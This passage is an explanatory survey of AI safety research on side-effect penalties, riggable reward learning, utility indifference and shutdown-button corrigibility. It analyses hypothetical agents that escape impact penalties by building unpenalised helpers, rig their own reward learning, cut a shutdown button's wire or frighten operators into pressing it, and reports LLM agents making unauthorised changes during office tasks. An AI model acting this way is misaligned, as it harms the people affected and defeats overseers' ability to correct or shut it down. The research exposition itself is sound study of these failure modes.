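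| AUP with inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, charging for losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | No | No | Yes |

The version of reachability in the last row used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected reachability to pass every test if it used their choices for both, so the row does not show that it is the worse measure.

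These agents also had perfect models of their worlds and planned nine steps ahead. A version of AUP that learned without a model disabled the off switch. It compared disabling the switch now with idling for one step, after which the agent could still disable it. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step spent switched on, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and idling first is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch changes the agent's future auxiliary reward by 250.

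Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight $\beta$ separately for each penalty and each grid world, using a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. The penalties' failures are therefore more informative than their successes, because a penalty failed only if none of the weights they tried worked. A success shows only that a good weight exists. They needed the hidden score to find that weight, and a designer who had the score could use it as the reward.

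### Is undoing an effect always bad?

The 2018 paper favoured the stepwise baseline because it prevents offsetting. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended the inaction baseline instead, because a careful agent should sometimes undo an effect.

Their example is an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with an inaction rollout, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel that penalty. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. A penalty on all changes would even penalise closing the door, since that changes the vase's future again. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison is with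 a world where the door was never opened and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

The stepwise baseline also fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. The 2018 paper gives the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing for a moment, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car would add nothing to the damage from that crash, so the agent is not penalised for it.

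The inaction baseline therefore encourages the agent to undo its effects, while the stepwise baseline does not. Neither distinguishes effects that are part of the task from those that are not. The agent should keep the vase off the belt because its task was to save the vase, but it should close the door because the task did not include leaving it open.

One proposal is to build this distinction into the task reward. In the numerical example, suppose the rule gives the 50 only at the end of the episode, and only if the vase is still whole. Under the inaction baseline, a lasting rescue then scores 18, putting the vase back scores −6, and leaving it alone scores 0. The agent no longer gains by offsetting, but it still has a reason to close doors. The designer only has to specify what should remain true after the task, which is easier than listing everything that could go wrong.

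The reward must still outweigh a penalty that grows for as long as the vase survives. In a 40-step episode, the penalty would be 72, and the agent would do best to let the vase break.

If rewards are rare, the designer can instead restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns one. After the rescue, the new baseline begins with the vase safely off the belt, so keeping it there adds no further penalty. But the new baseline also includes any damage the agent did on the way to the reward, so the designer must penalise that damage at the restart, including damage that has yet to appear.

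The 2020 paper also replaced the penalty with a reward for staying able to complete future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state. On its own, this reward leads to interference, because a future task might need the customer's sushi. The researchers therefore counted a future task only to the extent that an idle agent could also have completed it. They proved that, with this change, no policy in a deterministic world, where each action has one possible result, earns more of the extra reward than doing nothing.

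Agents given the exact reward caused no interference or side effects in the worlds small enough to compute it. When a neural network estimated the reward, agents interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per episode on average, against 0.64 without the comparison to an idle agent. In a puzzle with three boxes, they caused 1.04 side effects per episode, against 3 for an agent with no extra reward. The main experiments had no rescue task like the vase on the belt, so they don't show whether offsetting came back.

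### Larger and less predictable worlds

The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside small grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests and described both relative reachability and AUP as needing more research before they could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread.

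*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. The researchers trained a network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, then used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which the task reward ignored.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
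|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

In the same experiments, an agent with a simple penalty on differences from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing red cells and when building among more green cells, two tasks in which the world did not change by itself. When new cells appeared at random, this agent wandered and usually earned no reward. The starting-state baseline has the same weakness here as in the sushi restaurant.

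The main tests used the same environments as training, so those figures don't show how well the behaviour carries over to new ones. As the researchers raised the penalty for side effects, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

### Helpers that escape the penalty

AUP measures what one agent could achieve, so if that agent builds another, AUP can miss what the second agent could achieve. In early 2020, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, developed this objection in a series of posts that he combined in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

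Suppose an agent builds a helper that pursues the task reward without any penalty. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, so it is zero on every step from then on, whatever the helper does to the world.

The inaction baseline is harder to evade because it compares the actual world with one in which the helper never existed. But the penalty depends only on the first agent's abilities, and *Appendix*, a post in the same series, argues that a powerful helper could set these to almost any level. Suppose the agent could have earned 5 on some auxiliary reward without a helper. The helper could assist or obstruct the agent so that it can still earn exactly 5. The difference is then zero, even if the helper has transformed everything else. A penalty on changes to the world would still penalise the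 helper's effects.

One reply is that the agent has to build the helper first, and the penalty may apply to each step of the construction. Armstrong's case is least certain on whether the agent can avoid this penalty. He gives situations in which it could, but for the general claim he relies on the lack of any proof that avoidance is impossible, and he expects a superintelligent agent to find a way.

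Even if the penalty does apply to building a helper, it deters the agent only if the total penalty exceeds all the reward the helper later collects. If building the helper incurs a penalty of 30 and the helper collects a reward of 1 per step, the reward offsets the penalty after 30 steps. A larger penalty would delay this, but it would also discourage useful work, as it did in SafeLife. The grid-world tests can't show whether the penalty would prevent this behaviour, because their agents had no way to build a helper.

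A penalty based on the agent's own abilities can also miss ordinary damage. If the agent causes a vase to break on the other side of the planet, its abilities may not change. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* adds that a penalty may fail to cover a harmful action if nobody can predict its consequences well enough, and that competition encourages developers to skip safety measures that take time and computing power.

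### Tests with language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language models by replacing the auxiliary returns with judges' scores. They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was. Five judges, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each action on a separate concern such as honesty or harm. The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from those of a baseline action $a_0$:

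$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline is the available action with the fewest violations. The penalty weight changes during play. With a target rate of 10%, a step with a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01, so the weight holds steady when about one step in ten contains a violation.

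In one of the games, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

| Setting | Steps with avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

This method removes the need to guess the right penalty in advance, but it requires checking for violations after every step. Here, separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 acted as judges. They looked for harms that the researchers had named, so the method gives up part of the original aim of discouraging damage nobody had thought to list.

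*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often language models cause side effects during ordinary office work, though it did not test a penalty. It gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared what they did with a list of changes the user had authorised. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one type of task, a model asked to reply to a customer might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

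Compared with doing nothing, both the reply and the comment are changes. An impact penalty would penalise both and rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for the reply. A list of authorised changes distinguishes them directly, but someone has to write one for every task. The two approaches agree when a request is ambiguous, for example when two emails fit the user's description. The model should then ask before acting, so the list is empty and any change counts against the model. The models made a change anyway in 38.8% of these runs.

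In a smaller experiment with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%. It also lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

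## Paying on an event the system can influence

An impact penalty discourages changes of every kind, but sometimes the designer is worried about one event, because the reward depends on it and the system can bring it about. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert venue where only adults may drink. At the door, the robot gives each guest an "18 and over" wristband, refuses to give one, or asks for ID. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a reward of 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

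In their model, half the guests are adults, and looks are a correct guide to age two times in three. Asking for ID always reveals the truth, but the robot loses 1 for the inconvenience. If the robot decides without asking, there is a 1% chance that a human checks the guest's ID afterwards. The human corrects any mistake, and the robot loses 1 for making it.

Suppose a guest looks young, so the chance that they are an adult is one third.

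- **Give a wristband.** In one case out of 150, a human finds a minor and removes the wristband, and the robot loses 1. In all other cases it serves a drink and earns 1. The expected reward is $149/150 - 1/150 \approx 0.987$.
- **Refuse.** The robot usually serves no drink and earns nothing. In one case out of 300, a human finds an adult. The robot then loses 1 for the mistake and earns 1 for the drink, so the expected reward is 0.
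- **Ask for ID.** The robot loses 1 and serves a drink a third of the time, for an expected reward of about −0.667.

The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, and nearly half of all guests are minors who get drinks. It averages a reward of 0.99 per guest, compared with 0.497 if it gave wristbands only to guests who looked like adults.

Each part of the reward works on its own. With only the door rewards, the robot gives wristbands to guests who look like adults, and with only the bar rewards, it serves people who have wristbands. Together, they create a problem, because giving a guest a wristband at the door lets the robot earn the reward for serving them a drink at the bar. The fine would have to exceed 249 to stop the robot from giving wristbands to guests who look young, and that threshold would change with the rate of checks.

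### Riggable events and riggable learning

An event is riggable if the system can change its probability by choosing a different policy. The robot can make the share of guests with wristbands anything from 0.5% (by refusing everyone) to 99.5% (by refusing no one). The event that the next guest is an adult is unriggable, because its probability is 50% whatever the robot does.

The same problem arises when a system learns its reward function from people while it is already acting on what it has learned. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe such a learning process as a rule $P(R \mid h)$. Given a complete history $h$ of what the system did and observed, the rule assigns a probability to each candidate reward function $R$. The system then looks for the policy with the highest value:

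$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

The policy affects the history, and the history determines which reward function applies. The system can therefore raise its value either by doing well under the right goal or by arranging to be given an easier one.

A learning process is unriggable if the reward function it produces on average, $\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$, is the same for every policy, both at the start and after any partial history. Otherwise it is riggable.

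Uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. Let $\mu$ stand for an environment, which is a full account of how the world would respond to anything the system might do. A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ links environments to reward functions, and the system only has to work out which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The system's actions can then change how much it knows about the answer, but not the answer itself. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because someone who updates their beliefs correctly cannot expect new evidence to shift those beliefs in a direction chosen in advance.

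### The child who chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child's reward is 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because a medical career is harder. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents might say.

| What the child believes | What the choice of parent does | Type of process |
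|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing, since both give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Can change the answer, but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

The second process is influenceable because the child's conclusion can depend on which parent it asks. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of "banker", while one who asks the father becomes certain of "doctor". A fixed rule would have to link this environment with certainty to both banking and medicine, which is impossible.

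In the third case, the child isn't learning anything. Suppose that asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1, whichever career follows. The child can ask her and get $10 - 1 = 9$, or ask the father and get 1, so the child asks the mother in order to be judged by the easier goal. But this choice is certain to lose reward, because asking her is worse under either goal. A future banker would get 9 instead of 10, and a future doctor would get 0 instead of 1.

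Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove a converse, that for any riggable process, the candidate reward functions can be replaced with others that would make the best policy sacrifice reward in this way. A riggable process may therefore seem harmless because of the particular rewards involved.

### Why unriggable is not enough

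An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black in chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the system can swap the goals, so that it earns its reward if the other side wins.

The chance that the goal will be "white wins" is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the swap changes whether the goal matches the side the system plays. Suppose the system would win 30% of its games against a strong opponent, with no draws. If it swaps the goals, it can lose on purpose and collect the reward almost every time.

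One theorem appears to close the gap between the two conditions. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because the new process may use different goals. For the child with independent parents, the construction assigns these goals, where $R_B$ is the banker's reward function and $R_D$ the doctor's:

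- If both parents would say "banker", the goal is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$.
- If both would say "doctor", it is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$.
- If they would disagree, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$.

A child who hears "banker" from the mother now thinks it equally likely that the father agrees or disagrees. The average of the first and third goals is $R_B$, as before, but nobody intended a goal that penalizes a banker for success as a doctor. The two processes have the same expected rewards, so they have the same best policies. The chess player's process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, and the best policy under it is still to swap the goals and lose, so a process can be uninfluenceable and still reward the wrong thing.

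### Replacing the event with what would have happened

A thought experiment suggests a remedy. Suppose someone tells a system to maximise whatever reward function a person put in an envelope an hour ago. The system cannot change what is in the envelope, but if the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the system on, writing a message achieves nothing, because that message is no evidence of what the person would have written.

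Armstrong and colleagues use this idea to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$. For each environment, the calculation works out the histories that $\pi_0$ would have produced and applies the original learning rule to them:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

The system then uses its real observations only to judge which environment it is in. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the version for a single event a policy counterfactual. For the robot, they replace "the guest has a wristband" with "the guest would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID".

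Asking for ID reveals whether a guest is an adult, so the new event holds for adults and fails for minors. If the robot thinks the guest is an adult with probability $p$, serving a drink now earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, whether or not the guest has a wristband. The robot should serve only if $p$ is above one half. The fine for mistakes and the penalty for asking for ID stay the same.

| Guest | Action at the door | Expected reward before | Expected reward after |
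|---|---|---|---|
| Looks young | Give a wristband | 0.987 | −0.007 |
| Looks young | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Looks young | Ask for ID | −0.667 | −0.667 |
| Looks like an adult | Give a wristband | 0.993 | 0.333 |
| Looks like an adult | Refuse | 0 | 0.327 |
| Looks like an adult | Ask for ID | −0.333 | −0.333 |

Giving a wristband to a guest who looks young no longer earns the robot a drink sale and only risks a fine. The robot therefore refuses these guests both the wristband and the drink, and gives both to guests who look like adults.

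The remedy stops the robot from rigging the event but does not improve its judgement. A third of the guests who look like adults are minors, and the robot serves nearly all of them because asking for ID still reduces its reward too much. The share of all guests who are minors with drinks falls from 49.5% to 16.5%. The robot also turns away almost all the adults who look young.

The robot never has to follow the default policy. Always asking for ID would be a poor policy, with an expected reward of −1 per guest, but here it only defines the question the robot has to answer.

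### Learning experiments in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a version of the career example in a 4-by-3 grid. The agent can collect money one square to the north, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope one square to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent receives the average of the two reward functions.

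The standard agent uses the first answer it receives. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so its correct goal is whatever she would say. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set of beliefs, and scored the results against the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
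|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then returns for the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it must hear her say it before the banker's reward applies. The counterfactual agent goes directly to the money. In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking because either parent's answer would leave it with the harder goal. By its own calculation it earns 4.9, half of the banker's 10 minus the penalty for the move.

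The third row depends on the choice to treat the mother as the authority. If the father's answer were the correct one, the standard agent would have been right to ask him. The experiments show that riggable processes lead agents to ask pointless questions and deliberately stay ignorant, but they can't show that the designer chose the right default policy.

### An agent judged by the updates it would have received

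Everitt and colleagues apply the same remedy to an agent whose user can correct its reward function. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the reward function at first wrongly favours rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent steps onto the user's square. A standard agent can avoid this correction or flip the settings tiles itself.

The counterfactual agent evaluates a possible plan in these steps:

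1. It predicts the states that the plan would lead to and the updates that the user would make.
2. It uses this evidence to estimate what the user really wants.
3. It works out how the user would have updated the reward function if a fixed safe policy had been acting instead.
4. It scores the states from the first step with the reward function from the third.

If the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the user would have changed the reward function to favour diamonds had the agent followed that policy. The agent therefore collects diamonds, and it would gain nothing by changing the settings tiles.

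Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent's only reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about the hypothetical one. This conclusion assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Wanting information is usually good, but even when the learning process is uninfluenceable, it could lead the agent to interrogate the user forcefully to get the answer faster than people would like.

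### The default policy has to reveal something

Standing still is the most harmless default, but it would be useless as the safe policy in the same grid. The agent would never have met the user, so the user would never have corrected the mistake, and the hypothetical reward function would still favour rocks.

If we keep the wristband robot's probabilities the same and change only the default, the robot can behave in three different ways.

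| Default policy at the door | Chance that an adult would have a wristband | Chance that a minor would have one | What the robot does at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask for ID | 100% | 0% | Serves guests who are probably adults |
| Always refuse | 1% | 0% | Serves nobody |
| Always give a wristband | 100% | 99% | Serves everybody |

Under the second default, even a guest who is certainly an adult would probably have had no wristband, so serving them earns $2 \times 0.01 - 1 = -0.98$. Under the third, serving a known minor earns $2 \times 0.99 - 1 = 0.98$. Both defaults prevent the robot from rigging its reward, but neither makes it do what the venue wants. The designer needs a default that does not manipulate the event but still makes it a good indicator of what matters, and choosing one requires some understanding of the task.

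### The calculation needs a causal model

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the robot knows the true probabilities. If its estimates are wrong, they require the calculation to use the same wrong estimates. Otherwise the robot might disagree with the probabilities built into its reward and expect to change the calculated answer by choosing which evidence to create. Using the robot's own beliefs prevents this, but the answer can still be wrong.

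Everitt and colleagues' agent must likewise predict what a user would have done in a situation that never occurred. They argue that it can learn this if the user's updates come from stable causes that work the same way under the safe policy as they do in reality. In a more direct approach, the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward, so the designer must specify in advance how feedback relates to intentions, including feedback that the agent has corrupted. The counterfactual approach replaces that specification with a prediction problem, although solving it can take a lot of computation.

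Experiments alone can't settle some of these predictions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method that covers several earlier proposals, including counterfactual reward learning. The method divides the world into ordinary parts and delicate parts, such as a user's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. The agent evaluates an action by its effect on reward if the delicate parts developed as they would have under a default action, so it has no incentive to control them. Except for effects one step ahead, experiments alone can't determine this quantity, because no actual run combines the action's effects on the ordinary parts with the default action's effects on the delicate parts. The designer has to supply assumptions about how the world works.

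Farquhar and colleagues also point out that removing the incentive to influence something does not prevent accidental influence. A recommendation system with no incentive to change its users' politics may still change them as a side effect of showing users what they like to watch. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that it withstands accidental influence. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable but call proving stability an open challenge.

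### When people's actual choices stop counting

A policy counterfactual protects the event by disconnecting the reward from what actually happens, including what people actually decide. Suppose a manager removes the wristband of an adult who has drunk too much. If the reward depends only on whether the guest would have had a wristband had the robot asked for ID at the door, the robot still has a reason to keep serving him. Everitt and colleagues' agent has the same weakness, and may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

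Armstrong and colleagues accept that the conflict is hard to avoid. They expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" or as a "parent".

A person's preferences may also change for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose users' preferences can shift. One objective it analyses judges each step by the preferences the user would have had at that time without the system. Two of the paper's examples show where this works and where it doesn't.

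Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises his ratings as they come in will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps. If it instead uses the preferences Bob would have had without the system, it scores every conspiracy theory at −100 and shows him none.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never pursue it without encouragement, and he would hate being one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so a system rewarded according to the preferences he would have had without its influence pushes him into poetry. He then rates his life at −10 per step, but the objective doesn't count his actual unhappiness. It also gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, which may be the purpose of a therapy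 chatbot.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious objectives accepts a policy only if the user would consider it at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences they could develop. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a different construction, called a causal counterfactual, for when the aim is to keep people in control. The robot gains or loses reward for a drink only if the guest is one of the 1% whom a human checks. It gains 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor. The robot does not know in advance whom the human will check.

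At the bar, the wristband now matters again. A guest wearing one may be an adult whom a human has checked, but cannot be a minor whom a human has checked, because the human would have removed the wristband. Serving that guest can therefore only gain reward, while serving a guest without a wristband can only lose reward.

At the door, however, the robot gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. A guest who looks young has a 1 in 300 chance of being both an adult and checked. The human will make sure that a checked adult has a wristband whatever the robot does, so future drinks are worth 1/300 either way. Only the average fine differs. It is 2/300 for giving a wristband and 1/300 for refusing, so the robot refuses.

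Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a general version of this result. Once no later action can change the real event, the best policy is the one that the event calls for. For the manager's decision to have the same effect, the designer would have to define the rewarded cases to exclude any guest whose wristband a human has removed.

The construction works only if the system cannot influence which cases count and is never sure that the current case does not count. If the robot could recognise the guests whom nobody would check, it would neither gain nor lose by serving them, and their wristbands would no longer affect what it did.

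Everitt and colleagues suggest another way to keep control. Their combined design still learns from hypothetical updates, but it plans as if nobody will ever change the learning process, so it has no reason to resist such a change. If the hypothetical updates start to cause trouble, the user can switch to a process that uses the current reward function.

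## Paying as if an event could not happen

Under the causal counterfactual, the wristband robot gains or loses reward for a drink only if a human has checked the guest. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a blunter rule, under which the robot earns all its usual rewards for a guest, at the door and at the bar, if a human checks that guest, and nothing otherwise.

The reward then makes the robot plan as if a human will check everyone, even though it knows that checks are rare. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief. For example, a guest might look young and have a one in three chance of being an adult. If a check were certain, giving this guest a wristband would lead to a fine two times in three and a paid drink one time in three, for an average reward of $-\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. Refusing averages 0, so the robot refuses.

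### Why a constant reward removes an event from planning

Let $Z$ be the event that the designer wants the system to ignore, and let $p$ be its probability, which the system cannot change. The rule pays the ordinary reward $R$ if $Z$ does not happen and a constant $c$ if it does. The value of a policy is then

$$V(\pi) = p\,c + (1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid \text{not } Z]$$

The term $p\,c$ and the factor $1-p$ are the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid \text{not } Z]$. A system that was certain $Z$ could not happen would maximise the same quantity.

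Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a bet on a fair coin. Betting on tails wins 1 if the coin lands tails and loses 100 if it lands heads.

| Choice | Ordinary reward | Heads always pays 0 | Heads always pays 7 | Ordinary reward, but the system thinks heads is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on tails | −49.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Do not bet | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

With a constant reward for heads, the system takes the bet, and the size of the constant makes no difference.

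The size of the constant would matter if the system could swap the coin for a two-headed or two-tailed one. With a constant of 7, the system would ensure heads and earn 7, while with a constant of 0, it would ensure tails and earn 1 from the bet. So a constant reward makes a system act as if an event could not happen only when the system cannot influence that event, and a capable system may well be able to influence whether someone presses its off switch.

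### A shutdown button with a fixed payoff

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to trigger a detonator if the AI turns against humanity. The threat may not restrain the AI, because it can try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonator, so that it has no reason to interfere.

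In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied a milder version with a shutdown button. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Their system should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause a press. It should build other systems only if they obey the button too. Apart from these requirements, it should pursue its normal goal.

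A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set correctly. Suppose the pump system's normal work has an expected reward of 100, and there is a 20% chance that the operators will press the button. If shutting down earns $c$, leaving the button alone has an expected reward of $80 + 0.2c$.

- **If $c$ is too low**, the system prevents the press. Suppose it can cut the button's wire at a cost of 5. Cutting the wire is worth 95, which is the better choice if $c$ is below 75.
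- **If $c$ is too high**, the system causes the press. Suppose it can frighten the operators into shutting it down. That is worth $c$, which is the better choice if $c$ is above 100.

A payoff of 90 would work here, but the range of safe payoffs shifts with the value of the normal work. If the normal work becomes worth 200, cutting the wire is worth 195 and leaving the button alone is worth $160 + 0.2 \times 90 = 178$, so the system cuts the wire. The range also narrows as sabotage reduces the reward by less.

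Soares and colleagues consider the high payoff especially dangerous when the system can't reach the button itself, because the system might deliberately cause harm to get people to press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless defends building systems that want to be shut down. If such a system escaped control and could reach its own off switch, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. The paper argues that the risk of manipulation is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest.

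### Compensation payments

Another approach is to let the payoff follow the system's prospects. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a system that switches from one reward function, $R$, to another, $R'$. At the switch, after history $h$, it receives a one-off payment:

$$C = V^*(R, h) - V(R', h)$$

Here $V^*(R,h)$ is the most the system could have expected to earn from then on under the old reward, and $V(R',h)$ is what it expects to earn under the new one. Suppose the pump system could have expected to earn another 100 by pumping and expects to earn 30 in its new job. The payment is 70, which brings the total to 100. If the system had secretly prepared for the new job and expected to earn 60, the payment would be 40 and the total would still be 100.

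The system therefore gains nothing by resisting the switch, hastening it or preparing for it. Once it has received the compensating reward, it can get more reward only by doing the new task well. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the system acts optimally for the old reward before the switch and for the new one afterwards.

They also point out that the payment is unstable, because a system that deleted it from its own program would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest making the arrangement more stable by subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new job.

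For the shutdown button, Soares and colleagues analyse a payment that depends on the system's earlier action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

$U_N$ scores results by the normal goal, and $U_S$ scores them by how well the system shuts down. If someone presses the button, the system receives $U_S + f(a)$. The $U_S$ terms cancel on average, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$, the same expected score as when nobody presses it. The chance of a press therefore does not affect the expected score, even if the system can change that chance.

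This reward rule removes the system's incentive to cut the wire or frighten the operators. It also makes the system choose its actions as if nobody will ever press the button. The main objections to the method come from this effective disbelief.

### No reason to keep the button working

Suppose the system writes software for heavy building machinery. Making the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button takes extra time, which lowers the score by 1 under the normal goal. Machinery that ignores the button would be disastrous in a shutdown and would score −1,000 under $U_S$.

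| Software | Normal score if nobody presses | Shutdown score | Payment | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The system chooses the software that ignores the button, because the reward makes up for the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that it would not keep its shutdown behaviour working if doing so meant even the smallest loss under its normal goal. For the same reason, it might start a repair that would flood the street if someone stopped it halfway.

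The normal goal could include a penalty for ignoring the button. Soares and colleagues distrust such penalties because they give the system a reason to look for harmful actions the penalty does not cover. They report that a version of indifference by Armstrong avoids the problem with successor systems but makes the agent act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles. They expected this behavior to be hard to fix because compensating the system for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the method.

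It is also unclear how much effort the system should put into keeping the button working. If that took priority over everything else, the system might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Pressing the button after bad news

Suppose the normal goal gives the system 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal score given no press is 10. The payment raises the average total after a press to 10 as well. The system therefore expects 10 instead of 5 if it builds the arm, so it builds it, even though the coin is still as likely to land tails.

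Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. A system that can't reach its own shutdown button could get people to shut it down by doing damage whenever things went badly. If it expected people to shut it down after a result it scored highly, it would have a reason to change those people.

They thought counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. The payment could depend on what the system would have earned after the actual coin toss if nobody had pressed the button. After tails that is 0, so the total is 0 whether or not the system builds the arm. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula works this way if the history $h$ includes the toss. But it would still compensate the system for building machinery that ignores the button.

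### Forecasts that make themselves true

Effective disbelief is easier to use when the system can't control the event. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the idea to oracles, systems that can only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world because people read its answers and act on them.

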